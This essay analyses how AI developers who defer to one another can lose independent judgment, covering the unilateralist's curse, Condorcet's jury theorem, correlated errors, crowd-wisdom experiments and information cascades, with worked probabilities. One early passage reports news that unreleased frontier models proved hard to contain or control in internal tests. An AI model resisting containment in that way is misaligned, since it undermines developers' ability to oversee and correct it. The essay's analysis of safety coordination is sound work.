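# Herding and the loss of independent judgment when AI developers defer to one another

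## Why AI developers might defer to one another

A small number of companies and state projects can train a frontier AI system, meaning one at or near the limit of current capabilities. Each can release its system without the consent of the others, although a dangerous release would affect everyone. One safeguard would be for developers to defer to one another, so that none goes ahead with a release that most of the others oppose. But developers that defer may stop judging for themselves and converge on whatever choice the others make, whether or not it is right. Researchers call this herding. One developer's mistake can then spread to the rest, and comparing their opinions will no longer reveal it.

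Five developers might each build roughly the same kind of system, run their own tests, and want to release the system only if that would do the world more good than harm. If four conclude that it is too dangerous, but the fifth concludes that it is safe enough and releases it, the world gets the system despite the informed judgment of the other four, and their restraint makes no difference.

The AI industry came fairly close to this arrangement in 2026. In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access to just over 40 organisations so that they could secure their own code. Anthropic expected other companies to release similarly powerful models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By June, Anthropic had released a public model of the same class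 with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nobody overrode anyone else's judgment in that episode, but it shows that one developer's restraint can have little effect on whether such models are released when others are only months behind.

### The unilateralist's curse

In the standard analysis, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) define a unilateralist situation as one in which any member of a group can bring about an outcome for everybody, whatever the other members want. They show that if each member acts on its own judgment, the group will act more often than it should, even when every member means well and none has a bias towards acting. They call this effect the unilateralist's curse.

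The curse starts with the members knowing different things. A developer's signal is the evidence about a risk that only it has, chiefly the results of its own tests. Its own estimate is the one it reaches from that evidence before adjusting for what anyone else thinks. Real developers certainly have such signals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests.

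Let V* be the true value of releasing the system, counting all benefits and harms. V* is negative if release would do more harm than good. No developer knows V*, so each estimates it as V* + d, where d is the developer's error. A developer that underestimates the danger has a positive d. The errors are independent and follow a distribution F, where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x.

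Suppose V* is negative. A developer wrongly releases the system if V* + d comes out above zero, which requires an error larger than −V*. The chance of that is 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that the developer rightly holds back is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N developers hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is therefore

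1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose that V* = −1 and that errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so that the harm is about the size of a typical error. A single developer then makes the wrong choice 15.9% of the time. The chance of a harmful release is 29.2% with two developers, about 50% with four, and 57.8% with five. With five developers, exactly one goes wrong 39.8% of the time, as in the opening example, and these cases account for more than two thirds of the harmful releases.

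None of these developers is careless, but the group's behaviour depends on its highest estimate, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. With five developers and the errors assumed here, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.16 on average, so a system worth −1 looks, on average, slightly beneficial to the most optimistic developer. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

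The effect runs in only one direction. If the system is beneficial, all five developers would have to be too pessimistic for the world to lose it, and with V* = +1 that happens about once in ten thousand cases. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the article, that the chance of a wrongful release approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the system is so harmful that no possible error could make it look good. The chance still rises if the developers are generally pessimistic, though for a middling number of developers their pessimism may roughly offset the curse.

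### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, an agent acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce its likelihood of acting alone to the point where, if everyone did the same, the curse would no longer lead the group to act too often. The principle does not specify how to achieve this, but the article describes three models for doing so.

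Under collective deliberation, the five developers share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. If they then act on the average of their estimates, most of the error cancels, and the chance of releasing the harmful system falls from 57.8% to 1.3%. But sharing is slow, and some evidence may be dangerous to share. People who have seen the same facts can also still disagree about what those facts imply.

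Under the meta-rationality model, each developer adjusts its estimate of the system's value. The fifth developer might learn that the other four disagree and move its estimate towards theirs. It can also correct its estimate without hearing from them, because its decision matters only if all the others have held back. It should therefore assume that its first estimate is the highest of the five and lower it accordingly. Both adjustments are deference in belief, which means changing one's estimate towards that of others, and they produce the developer's all-things-considered estimate.

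Under moral deference, the remaining model, developers keep their own estimates. The fifth developer still thinks the system is safe enough and says so, but does not release it, because it accepts a rule that gives the decision to the group or to one member. This is deference in action, which means doing as the group or its rule directs, whatever one's own estimate. The article's slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought". It is less clear than the model suggests that developers could do both.

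These models differ a good deal in how much protection they give. Suppose that before any tests V* is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two meta-rational developers should then release only if their estimates exceed 0.54, and four only if their estimates exceed 1. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.1 for five. The table compares the rules for five developers, for a harmful system and an equally beneficial one.

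| Rule the five developers follow | Chance of releasing a harmful system (V* = −1) | Chance of withholding a beneficial system (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Each releases only above a threshold of about 1.1 | about 8% | about 5% |
| One developer, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All share their evidence and act on the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

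Even an arbitrary rule, such as the article's example of letting the tallest person decide, helps by returning the group to the error rate of a single judge. A majority vote does far better, and each developer has to report only whether its estimate is above or below zero. It also handles outliers well, since a wildly optimistic developer still has only one vote. Every rule that lowers the risk of a harmful release also withholds more beneficial systems, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful ones are. The figures for the vote and the average also depend heavily on the developers' errors being independent.

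AI developers could defer to existing laws or customs that restrain unilateral action. If they cannot communicate, each could imagine how a vote among them would go and act on the imagined result. They could also agree on a new rule, as a large group of American microbiologists did in 1974. The microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work.

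Deciding who votes is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who judged the project a bad idea early on and so never developed the ability. An AI company that declined to train such a system would have no vote on its release, so the electorate would lean towards optimists from the start. One could extend the vote to outside experts or to everyone the release would affect, but outsiders may lack the evidence needed to decide.

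### Goodwill and competition

In the model, all five developers want the same thing and disagree only about the facts, but real developers also compete. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested agents can go wrong because their interests diverge from the common good or because they overestimate even the benefit to themselves. Better estimates would help only with the second problem.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes the whole prize, while a catastrophe would hit all the rivals equally. Because the loss from a catastrophe appears in the same form in every player's payoff, it cancels out when a player weighs deploying now against waiting, so the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision. Developers in that position could pool their evidence perfectly and still race. They are the opposite extreme from the well-meaning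 developers in the curse, and the result depends on the winner taking everything, which is probably too strong an assumption for AI companies.

Actual companies seem to lie somewhere in between. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down alone. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the same incentive problem between the United States and China, but they treat the curse as a separate worry. They argue that even actors that try to behave responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may determine the outcome.

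An episode from September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced his company from a coordinated slowdown. The dispute, which looks like four against one, was about pace rather than the release of a particular system. Zuckerberg argued that every lab already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to set a safe pace for itself, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He did not offer a lower estimate of the risk.

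The curse also arises when any one member can spoil something that needs everybody's cooperation, because the member with the lowest opinion of the plan then decides the outcome. A slowdown fits that description, since *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) argues that it is only as effective as its weakest link. The principle of conformity applies to Meta's refusal if Meta judged the plan differently. If Meta refused because it stood to gain by carrying on, the principle helps little, and the other companies would need a binding rule.

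### Where the curse matters most

Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, accepted the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) but questioned how often it matters in practice, since societies have institutions that catch individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, even though rival researchers might hold it back, because many later stages of testing exist to find such dangers. Entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless are usually wrong, but society still gains from their attempts.

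Armstrong therefore thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, and he names three areas. The first is tail risks, the small chances of extreme harm. Such disasters are too rare for institutions to have learned from them, and with so little data, different actors will reach very different estimates, which makes the curse stronger. The second is weakly regulated activity, where nobody downstream will stop a bad decision. The third is new technology, which regulators seldom anticipate and which a large technology company can release to a great many people at once. Armstrong remarked that future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, would fall into all three areas.

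That future has largely arrived, and the companies themselves do not consider existing rules sufficient. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in December 2026. Their motives may be mixed. Research described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that firms may support regulation because shared constraints relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Until such limits exist, much of the protection has to come from the developers' own restraint, and on Armstrong's reasoning, some form of deference is most useful in that situation.

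Bostrom and colleagues admit that much intellectual progress came from people who defied their peers. One of their explanations is that earlier scholars deferred too much for other reasons, so the curse pushed them back towards a healthier balance. In their working paper, they add that removing the curse alone could make matters worse where a strong herd mentality persists. The low error rates in the table assume that five developers each examine their own signal and form their own estimate, which they may not do if they all know in advance that they will defer.

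## How shared errors weaken a group's judgment

Taking a vote or an average of five developers' opinions corrects individual mistakes well only if those mistakes are independent, meaning that when one developer overestimates a system's safety, the others are no more likely than usual to overestimate it too. If the developers tend to make the same mistakes, combining their opinions corrects much less, and if they all copy one developer, it corrects nothing.

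### Why many judgments beat one

The classic argument for trusting a group is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns questions with two possible answers, such as whether a system is safe enough to release. The theorem assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the judges are independent, meaning that learning one is right does not change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

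Take five judges who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are. There are ten ways for exactly three to be right and five ways for exactly four, so the chance is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, although nobody in the group does better than 70%. A large enough group can be reliable even when its members are barely better than chance. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives the example of voters who are each right 51% of the time. The majority is right 62% of the time in a group of 250 such voters and 98% of the time in a group of 10,000.

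Numerical estimates benefit in a similar way. Some developers will overestimate the value of a release and others will underestimate it, so their errors partly cancel in the average. If five independent errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as, in a sense, the reverse of the jury theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, while its highest estimate, which decides the outcome when developers act alone, tends to get further above it. Pooling combines the estimates by a vote, a mean or a median, so the decision depends on something close to the average instead.

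### What correlation does to an average

Let ρ be the correlation between any two developers' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Each error has variance σ², the square of its standard deviation. The sum of n errors has a variance made up of n terms of σ², one for each developer, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Averaging divides this total by n², so the variance of the average error is

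σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. It follows that n correlated judgments are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For five developers, this effective number of judgments is 5 when ρ is 0, but 2.3 when ρ is 0.3 and 1.5 when ρ is 0.6.

Adding more developers helps little because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3 the ceiling is 3.3, and a hundred developers come very close to it. Each developer's error can be split into a private part, which differs between developers, and a shared part, which is the same for all of them. Averaging removes the private part but leaves the shared part, however many estimates are included. In the running example of a harmful system with V* = −1, an unlimited number of developers with a correlation of 0.3 would still release the system 3.4% of the time if they acted on their average,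 compared with 1.3% for five independent developers.

Shared errors also weaken majority votes. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that when votes are correlated, a majority vote is still more accurate than the average voter, provided the average correlation is low enough. In 2004, Franz Dietrich and Christian List examined the case in which all jurors see the same evidence. They showed that as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

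AI developers would be in that position if they all relied on the same public safety test. If the test points the right way 90% of the time and each developer reads it correctly 75% of the time, each developer is right 70% of the time overall, as in the first example. A majority of five is then right 81.7% of the time instead of 83.7%, which is a small loss. But a majority of a thousand developers would be right only about 90% of the time, because about three quarters of them would be wrong whenever the test pointed the wrong way.

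*Jury theorems* separates two conclusions people draw from Condorcet's result: that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and that huge groups are practically infallible. The second depends much more heavily on independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a version of the theorem without it, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Consulting another developer is therefore usually worthwhile even if its errors partly overlap with everyone else's, but it would be a mistake to treat five agreeing developers as five separate confirmations.

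### Five developers with shared errors

The table shows how often five developers would release a harmful system (V* = −1) when each developer's error has a standard deviation of 1. A correlation of 1 between their errors is equivalent to everyone copying the same developer.

| Rule the five developers follow | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 57.8% | 47.9% | 38.0% | 15.9% |
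| Majority vote | 3.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 15.9% |
| All act on the average | 1.3% | 6.6% | 11.3% | 15.9% |
| Effective number of judgments | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1 |

Copying partly relieves the curse by lowering the chance of a harmful release from 57.8% to 15.9%, about three quarters of the reduction that averaging independent estimates would achieve. But copying uses only one of the five signals, and the chance of a harmful release is still about 12 times as high as it would be with averaging.

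The effect of correlation differs between rows. Developers who act alone do less damage when they share errors, because their highest estimate is then less extreme. Shared errors make a vote or an average less reliable, and even a low correlation removes most of the benefit of combining estimates. At a correlation of 0.3, the vote already fails two and a half times as often as it does with independent estimates.

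For a beneficial system (V* = +1), the error is failing to release it. Independent developers who act alone hardly ever make that error, but those who copy one developer make it 15.9% of the time. The vote and the average have the same error rates as before. Copying makes one kind of error less common and the other more common, while pooling independent estimates keeps both rare.

A developer that the other four copy could try to make up for their missing evidence by releasing only systems that look clearly beneficial. To match the vote's 3.1% chance of a harmful release, it would have to require an estimate above about 0.87. It would then withhold about 45% of beneficial systems, compared with 3.1% under the vote.

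#### When one error costs more than the other

The comparison so far treats the two errors as equally bad, but releasing a harmful system may be worse than holding back a beneficial one. A developer can usually release a withheld system later, while a harmful release may be impossible to undo. Suppose harmful and beneficial systems are equally common, losing a beneficial system counts as a loss of 1, and releasing a harmful one counts as a loss of 10. The expected loss for each pair of systems, one harmful and one beneficial, is then about 5.8 if the developers act alone, 1.7 if they all copy one developer, 0.34 if they vote and 0.14 if they act on the average.

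Acting alone beats copying only if losing a benefit is at least 2.6 times as bad as a harmful release. That could be true of a system that helps defend against an urgent danger. Even then, voting and averaging would do better than copying, because they make both errors less often when the estimates are independent.

When releasing a harmful system is worse than withholding a beneficial one, a group can also raise the number of votes it requires. If four of the five developers must approve a release, the group releases only 0.3% of harmful systems but withholds 18% of beneficial ones. This rule beats a simple majority once a harmful release is more than about 5.3 times as bad as a lost benefit. Requiring all five to agree becomes the best of these voting rules only when a harmful release is about 149 times as bad. It releases 0.01% of harmful systems but withholds 57.8% of beneficial ones.

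Strict voting rules depend on independence even more than majority voting does. If the correlation is 0.6, all five developers will wrongly approve a harmful system 2.4% of the time, more than 200 times as often as with independent errors. If they copy one another completely, the figure is 15.9% under any of these rules, so giving every developer a veto adds no protection.

### Following a better-informed leader

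Copying looks wasteful partly because the example gives all five developers equally good evidence. In reality, one developer may have run better tests or understand a certain danger unusually well. The others would then become more accurate by listening to it, but the group would benefit only if that gain made up for the independence they lost.

Estlund argues that the jury theorem can apply to voters who influence one another, and that deference need not reduce their independence at all. He was answering the philosopher John Rawls and others, who had thought it could not. The theorem requires only that one voter's being right does not make another more likely to be right. Two voters can both listen to the same leader and still meet that condition.

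In one example, a leader who does not vote is right 80% of the time, and two voters each start out right 55% of the time. The voters begin to agree with the leader more often than they would by chance, and each is now right 60% of the time. Both are right together 36% of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so their correctness is still independent. Condorcet's jury theorem therefore still applies, and because each voter has improved, a majority of such voters is also right more often.

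The numbers in this example are unusual because two patterns cancel exactly, leaving no overall correlation between the two voters' correctness. The voters always match each other when the leader is wrong, but disagree more often than chance would predict when the leader is right. If each voter decided separately how far to trust the leader, which would be more natural, their correctness would be correlated, but with Estlund's figures the correlation would be only about 0.01. His main point therefore still holds, at least for light deference.

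Estlund recognises that heavy deference is different. If two voters always follow a leader who is right 70% of the time, each is also right 70% of the time, but they are always right or wrong together, so their two votes provide no more evidence than one.

In the jury example, five developers are each right 70% of the time on their own evidence, and an outside leader is right 80% of the time. On each question, every developer separately decides whether to copy the leader or use its own evidence.

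| How often each developer copies the leader | Accuracy of each developer | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 83.7% |
| One time in five | 72% | 84.8% |
| Half the time | 75% | 82.6% |
| Always | 80% | 80.0% |

A little copying makes the majority slightly more accurate, but a lot makes it less accurate. Each developer's own accuracy, however, rises with every increase in copying shown in the table. A developer that cares only about being right itself therefore has an incentive to copy the leader, even when this makes the majority worse.

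Copying a leader completely improves a group's judgment only if the leader is more accurate than a majority vote of members judging independently, which is much harder than being more accurate than any one member. In the example with V* = −1, the leader would need about 3.5 times as much evidence as an ordinary developer to match a vote among five, and five times as much to match their average. An AI company might conceivably have that much more evidence on a narrow question about its own system, but this seems much less likely for a broad judgment about whether the benefits of a release outweigh its dangers.

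The group must also know whom to follow. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* reports simulations in which averaging members' independent answers beat discussion when members had similar skills. When skills varied widely, discussion did better in the long run, because members learned who performed best and ignored the rest. Learning this takes repeated questions and reliable feedback. Developers get such feedback on small failures but hardly ever on the catastrophes that matter most, so a developer's reputation for good judgment about catastrophes may rest on very little evidence.

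### Experiments on influenced estimates

Several experiments have tested what happens to a group's accuracy when people see one another's estimates. A simple identity, known as the diversity prediction theorem, helps to make sense of the results:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

Errors here are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. If the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130, their average individual error is 650 and their diversity is 625. The error of their average guess, 105, is the difference between the two, 25. When people influence one another, their individual errors and their diversity usually both fall. The group's estimate becomes more accurate if the average individual error falls by more than the diversity does, and less accurate if it falls by less.

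In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. They estimated each answer five times in a row. On two questions they saw none of the others' estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everybody's estimates. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

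When students could see each other's estimates, the estimates converged strongly, but the group's collective error hardly changed. By the identity above, the individual estimates must have improved. But the truth now lay further from the middle of the estimates, so a decision-maker who relied on their range was more likely to be misled. The students had also become more confident. A group of developers could likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate as a group if they compared notes, moved closer together and took their agreement as fresh evidence that they were right.

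In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) obtained a more favourable result. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Most belonged to networks of 40, and the rest were in control groups and did not see other people's answers. Everyone first gave an independent estimate and then had two chances to revise it. In 13 networks, everyone was connected to four others and saw the average of their estimates. Another 13 networks were star-shaped, with 39 people who saw only the estimate of one central person.

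In the equal networks, the spread of estimates shrank by 43%, but the group's average became more accurate. Its error fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it improved in 12 of the 13 networks. Individual error fell further, from 0.99 to 0.76. The control groups' averages did not change significantly, so the improvement did not come simply from having a second and third try.

If everyone moves towards their neighbours to the same degree, the group's average should barely change. In this study, the average became more accurate because people who were further from the truth revised their estimates more, even when the researchers controlled for how far each person's estimate was from their neighbours'. Accurate people changed their estimates less, so the others moved towards them. Groups where this pattern was stronger also improved more.

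The accuracy of the star networks depended on the person at the centre, whom the researchers had chosen at random. When that person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Choosing a better person for the centre would have been difficult, because accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another, with a correlation of about 0.04 for questions about amounts and 0.03 for questions about percentages. But these were guessing games for the general public, and expertise in AI safety probably carries over better from one question to the next.

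In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied people with more expertise and more at stake, on Estimize, a website where financial analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings. Before making a forecast, users could open a page showing the current consensus and other people's forecasts. The study covered 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015, and Da and Huang could tell from the website's records who had opened the page before forecasting.

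Users who had looked at the page made more accurate individual forecasts but gave less weight to what they knew themselves. For 2,127 announcements, Da and Huang could compare the consensus of users who had looked with that of users who had not. The consensus of those who had not looked was more accurate 59% of the time. These users were often worse forecasters individually, but their errors differed more and so cancelled out more. The table about following a leader shows the same effect, as individual developers become more accurate while their majority becomes less accurate.

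People who choose to look may differ from those who do not, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the company. They hid the information from randomly selected users, asked for a blind forecast, then revealed the page and let them revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate for ten, the revised consensus was better for two, and one was a tie. The sample was small, but the results convinced the company to hide the consensus from all users before they forecast, starting in November 2015. Its consensus became more accurate in the following year.

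### Why influence helps some groups and harms others

Sample size may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a dissertation that includes the network experiment, argues that the Zurich groups were too small to reveal a modest improvement. Simulations based on the Zurich data support this explanation. Sample size cannot explain the Estimize result, however, because influence there made the consensus measurably worse.

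A more important difference is what people converge on. If five developers with independent evidence all adopt the average of their first estimates, they agree completely, with a correlation of 1, but the group loses no accuracy because each member now holds the average. The chance of releasing the harmful system is then 1.3%. If they all adopt one developer's estimate, they agree just as completely, but the chance is 15.9%. The formula for the effective number of judgments is consistent with this, because it compares a group with a single member, and in the first case every member has become much more accurate. An outsider who sees only the final agreement cannot tell which happened.

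Conditions in the equal networks were favorable because everyone recorded an independent estimate before seeing anyone else's, and nobody had more connections than anyone else. On Estimize, by contrast, users forecast one after another, so early forecasts could influence all the later ones. Da and Huang found that early errors were more likely to survive into the final consensus when more of the later users had looked at the page showing earlier forecasts. Users also leaned towards the forecasts of influential users, who were no more accurate than the others.

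The order in which developers publish can by itself considerably weaken the group's judgment. Suppose five developers publish their estimates in turn, each giving half the weight to its own evidence and half to the average published so far. The first developer's evidence ends up with 49% of the weight in the final average and the last developer's with 10%. The five estimates are then worth only 3.2 independent ones, and the chance of releasing the harmful system rises from 1.3% to 3.6%. That is still far better than copying one developer, but the developers could have avoided the loss by writing down their estimates before reading anyone else's.

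The best way to share influence within a group also depends on how its first estimates are spread. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich study and the network experiment. Groups did better with equal influence when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their centre, but better with concentrated influence when a few estimates were far too high. A few extreme guesses can badly distort a simple average, whereas a person picked at random to lead the group is unlikely to have made one of them.

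This could favour deference among AI developers, whose estimates of a rare catastrophe may well differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but concentrating influence is only one way to deal with extreme estimates, and a wasteful one. The Zurich students' first guesses at Switzerland's population density had an ordinary average of 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Their median was 130, and their geometric mean, which reduces the pull of extreme guesses by averaging logarithms, was 132. Across all six questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate 77% of the time on a logarithmic scale, while the ordinary average was closer only 21% of the time on the original scale. Five developers with very different risk estimates could also take a median or a geometric mean, which would limit an outlier's influence without making anyone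 copy a leader.

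## How following others hides what each developer knows

A median or an average can combine only the estimates that developers disclose. Rivals can see a developer release a system, but they may never see the test results behind the decision, so they have to infer the developer's evidence from its choice. This works well for the first developer to decide. Once developers start following one another, their choices reveal less about their own evidence, and soon they reveal nothing about it.

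### The cascade model

The economist Abhijit Banerjee described this process in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described it independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In these models, people are rational and follow others because that gives them the best chance of being right, not because they want to conform for its own sake.

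Suppose several developers have each built the same kind of system and decide in turn whether to release their own version. At the start, the system is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each developer's tests give it a signal that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others' signals. Each developer sees what earlier developers chose but not what their tests found. It wants only its own choice to be right, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

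The first developer has only its own signal, so it releases if that signal is favourable and holds back otherwise. The second developer can therefore infer the first one's signal. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two signals conflict, they cancel out and it follows its own. Since both developers act on their own signals, anyone watching can tell what their tests found.

If the first two developers both release, the third knows of two favourable signals, so even if its own is unfavourable, the system is still 70% likely to be beneficial. The third developer therefore releases regardless of its own test results, and its choice reveals nothing about them. The fourth developer has the same two signals plus its own, so it releases too, as does everyone after it. This is an information cascade, in which each developer rationally follows earlier choices regardless of its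 own signal. Two refusals at the start cause a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two developers disagree, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first.

The first two developers are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two. The chance that the sequence settles on the wrong choice is therefore

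0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 = 15.5%

This figure is the same no matter how many developers follow. The majority of 15 independent signals is wrong only 5% of the time, and by the jury theorem the majority of a larger number would be wrong even less often. Cascades also start quickly. One has begun after two developers in 58% of cases, and after four in 82%.

With five developers, following others reduces the group's accuracy only slightly. The majority of their choices is wrong 18.1% of the time if they decide in turn, compared with 16.3% if they judge independently. Following is a good policy for each developer. The fifth, for example, is right 81.9% of the time, compared with 70% if it judged alone. The harm comes when others treat the resulting agreement as strong evidence. Five releases in a row make it 84.5% likely that the system is beneficial, because only the first two are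 informative, but an observer who mistook them for five independent judgments would estimate the probability at 98.6%.

The rule for ties affects the chance of ending in the wrong cascade. In the original model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, an undecided person tosses a coin, so the second choice is a less reliable guide to the second signal. The chance of a wrong cascade is then 24.7%, compared with 15.5% when an undecided person follows their own signal. A developer that stubbornly goes by its own tests therefore helps those that come later. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, makes the same point about overconfident people, who reveal more of their evidence because they trust it too much.

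### What breaks a cascade

A cascade of a hundred developers still rests on only two signals, so it is fragile. Suppose everyone has been releasing, and then a public test, as accurate as one developer's own tests, suggests that the system is harmful. That result cancels one of the two favourable signals. If the next developer's own signal is unfavourable, it has equal evidence for and against release, so it follows its own tests and holds back. Developers' choices therefore reveal what their own tests found again.

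In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much a little public evidence helps when signals are right 75% of the time. Without any, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

However, public evidence can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose a public test that is right 71% of the time comes out before anyone has decided. It is slightly more accurate than any developer's own signal, so every developer follows it. Their choices are then wrong 29% of the time, whereas without the test the error rate would have settled at 15.5%. An early test has to be right more than 84.5% of the time to improve on the ordinary cascade.

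A better-informed developer has the same two effects, depending on when it decides. If it goes first and everyone knows its tests are slightly better, the others follow it, and the group uses one signal instead of two. If it comes later, it can break a cascade, provided its tests are right more than 84.5% of the time. The others notice that it went against the earlier decisions, which an ordinary developer would not have done. If its tests are 90% accurate, its refusal to release slightly outweighs two earlier releases, so the next developer goes by its own signal.

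It would therefore be better for the best-informed developers to decide last. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts still use a similar order. But without such a rule, the best-informed developer will probably go first, because it has the least to gain from waiting.

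#### More than two choices

A developer that can only release or withhold makes the same choice across a wide range of beliefs, so its choice reveals little about what it knows. With enough options, its choice usually reveals more, because on a continuous scale even a small difference in evidence generally leads to a different choice. Banerjee's model is an exception. People in it gain only by choosing exactly the right point, so copying someone who may have found it is better than choosing a point nearby.

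Adding a few options can hide more of what developers know, though. In an example from the survey, the right choice is 0 in one state of the world and 1 in the other, and the loss from a mistake is the square of its distance from the right choice. Suppose 0 means withholding a system and 1 means releasing it fully. If these are the only options and each developer's signal is right 70% of the time, the first developer follows its signal, with an expected loss of 0.3. If a limited release halfway between them is added, its loss is 0.25 in either state, so the first developer chooses it regardless of its signal. The second developer learns nothing from that choice and makes the same one, as does every developer after it.

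The root-mean-square error of the eventual choice is 0.39 with two options and 0.5 with three. With five options it falls below 0.2, because the first developer chooses 0.25 or 0.75 and so reveals its signal. When signals are right only 51% of the time, the error with 49 options is no lower than with three. A limited release may well be prudent for other reasons, but if every developer would choose one regardless of its evidence, their agreement does not show that it is the right choice.

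#### Publishing estimates

The most direct remedy is for developers to publish their estimates along with their choices, even when they follow others' choices. After two releases, the third developer will release whatever its own signal is, but it will put the chance that the system is beneficial at 92.7% if that signal is favourable and at 70% if it is unfavourable. Others can therefore infer its signal from its published estimate. The fourth developer then has three earlier signals to count, the fifth has four, and enough unfavourable ones will reverse the group's choice. A developer that could count 15 signals would be wrong 5% of the time, and the error rate would keep falling as more developers published.

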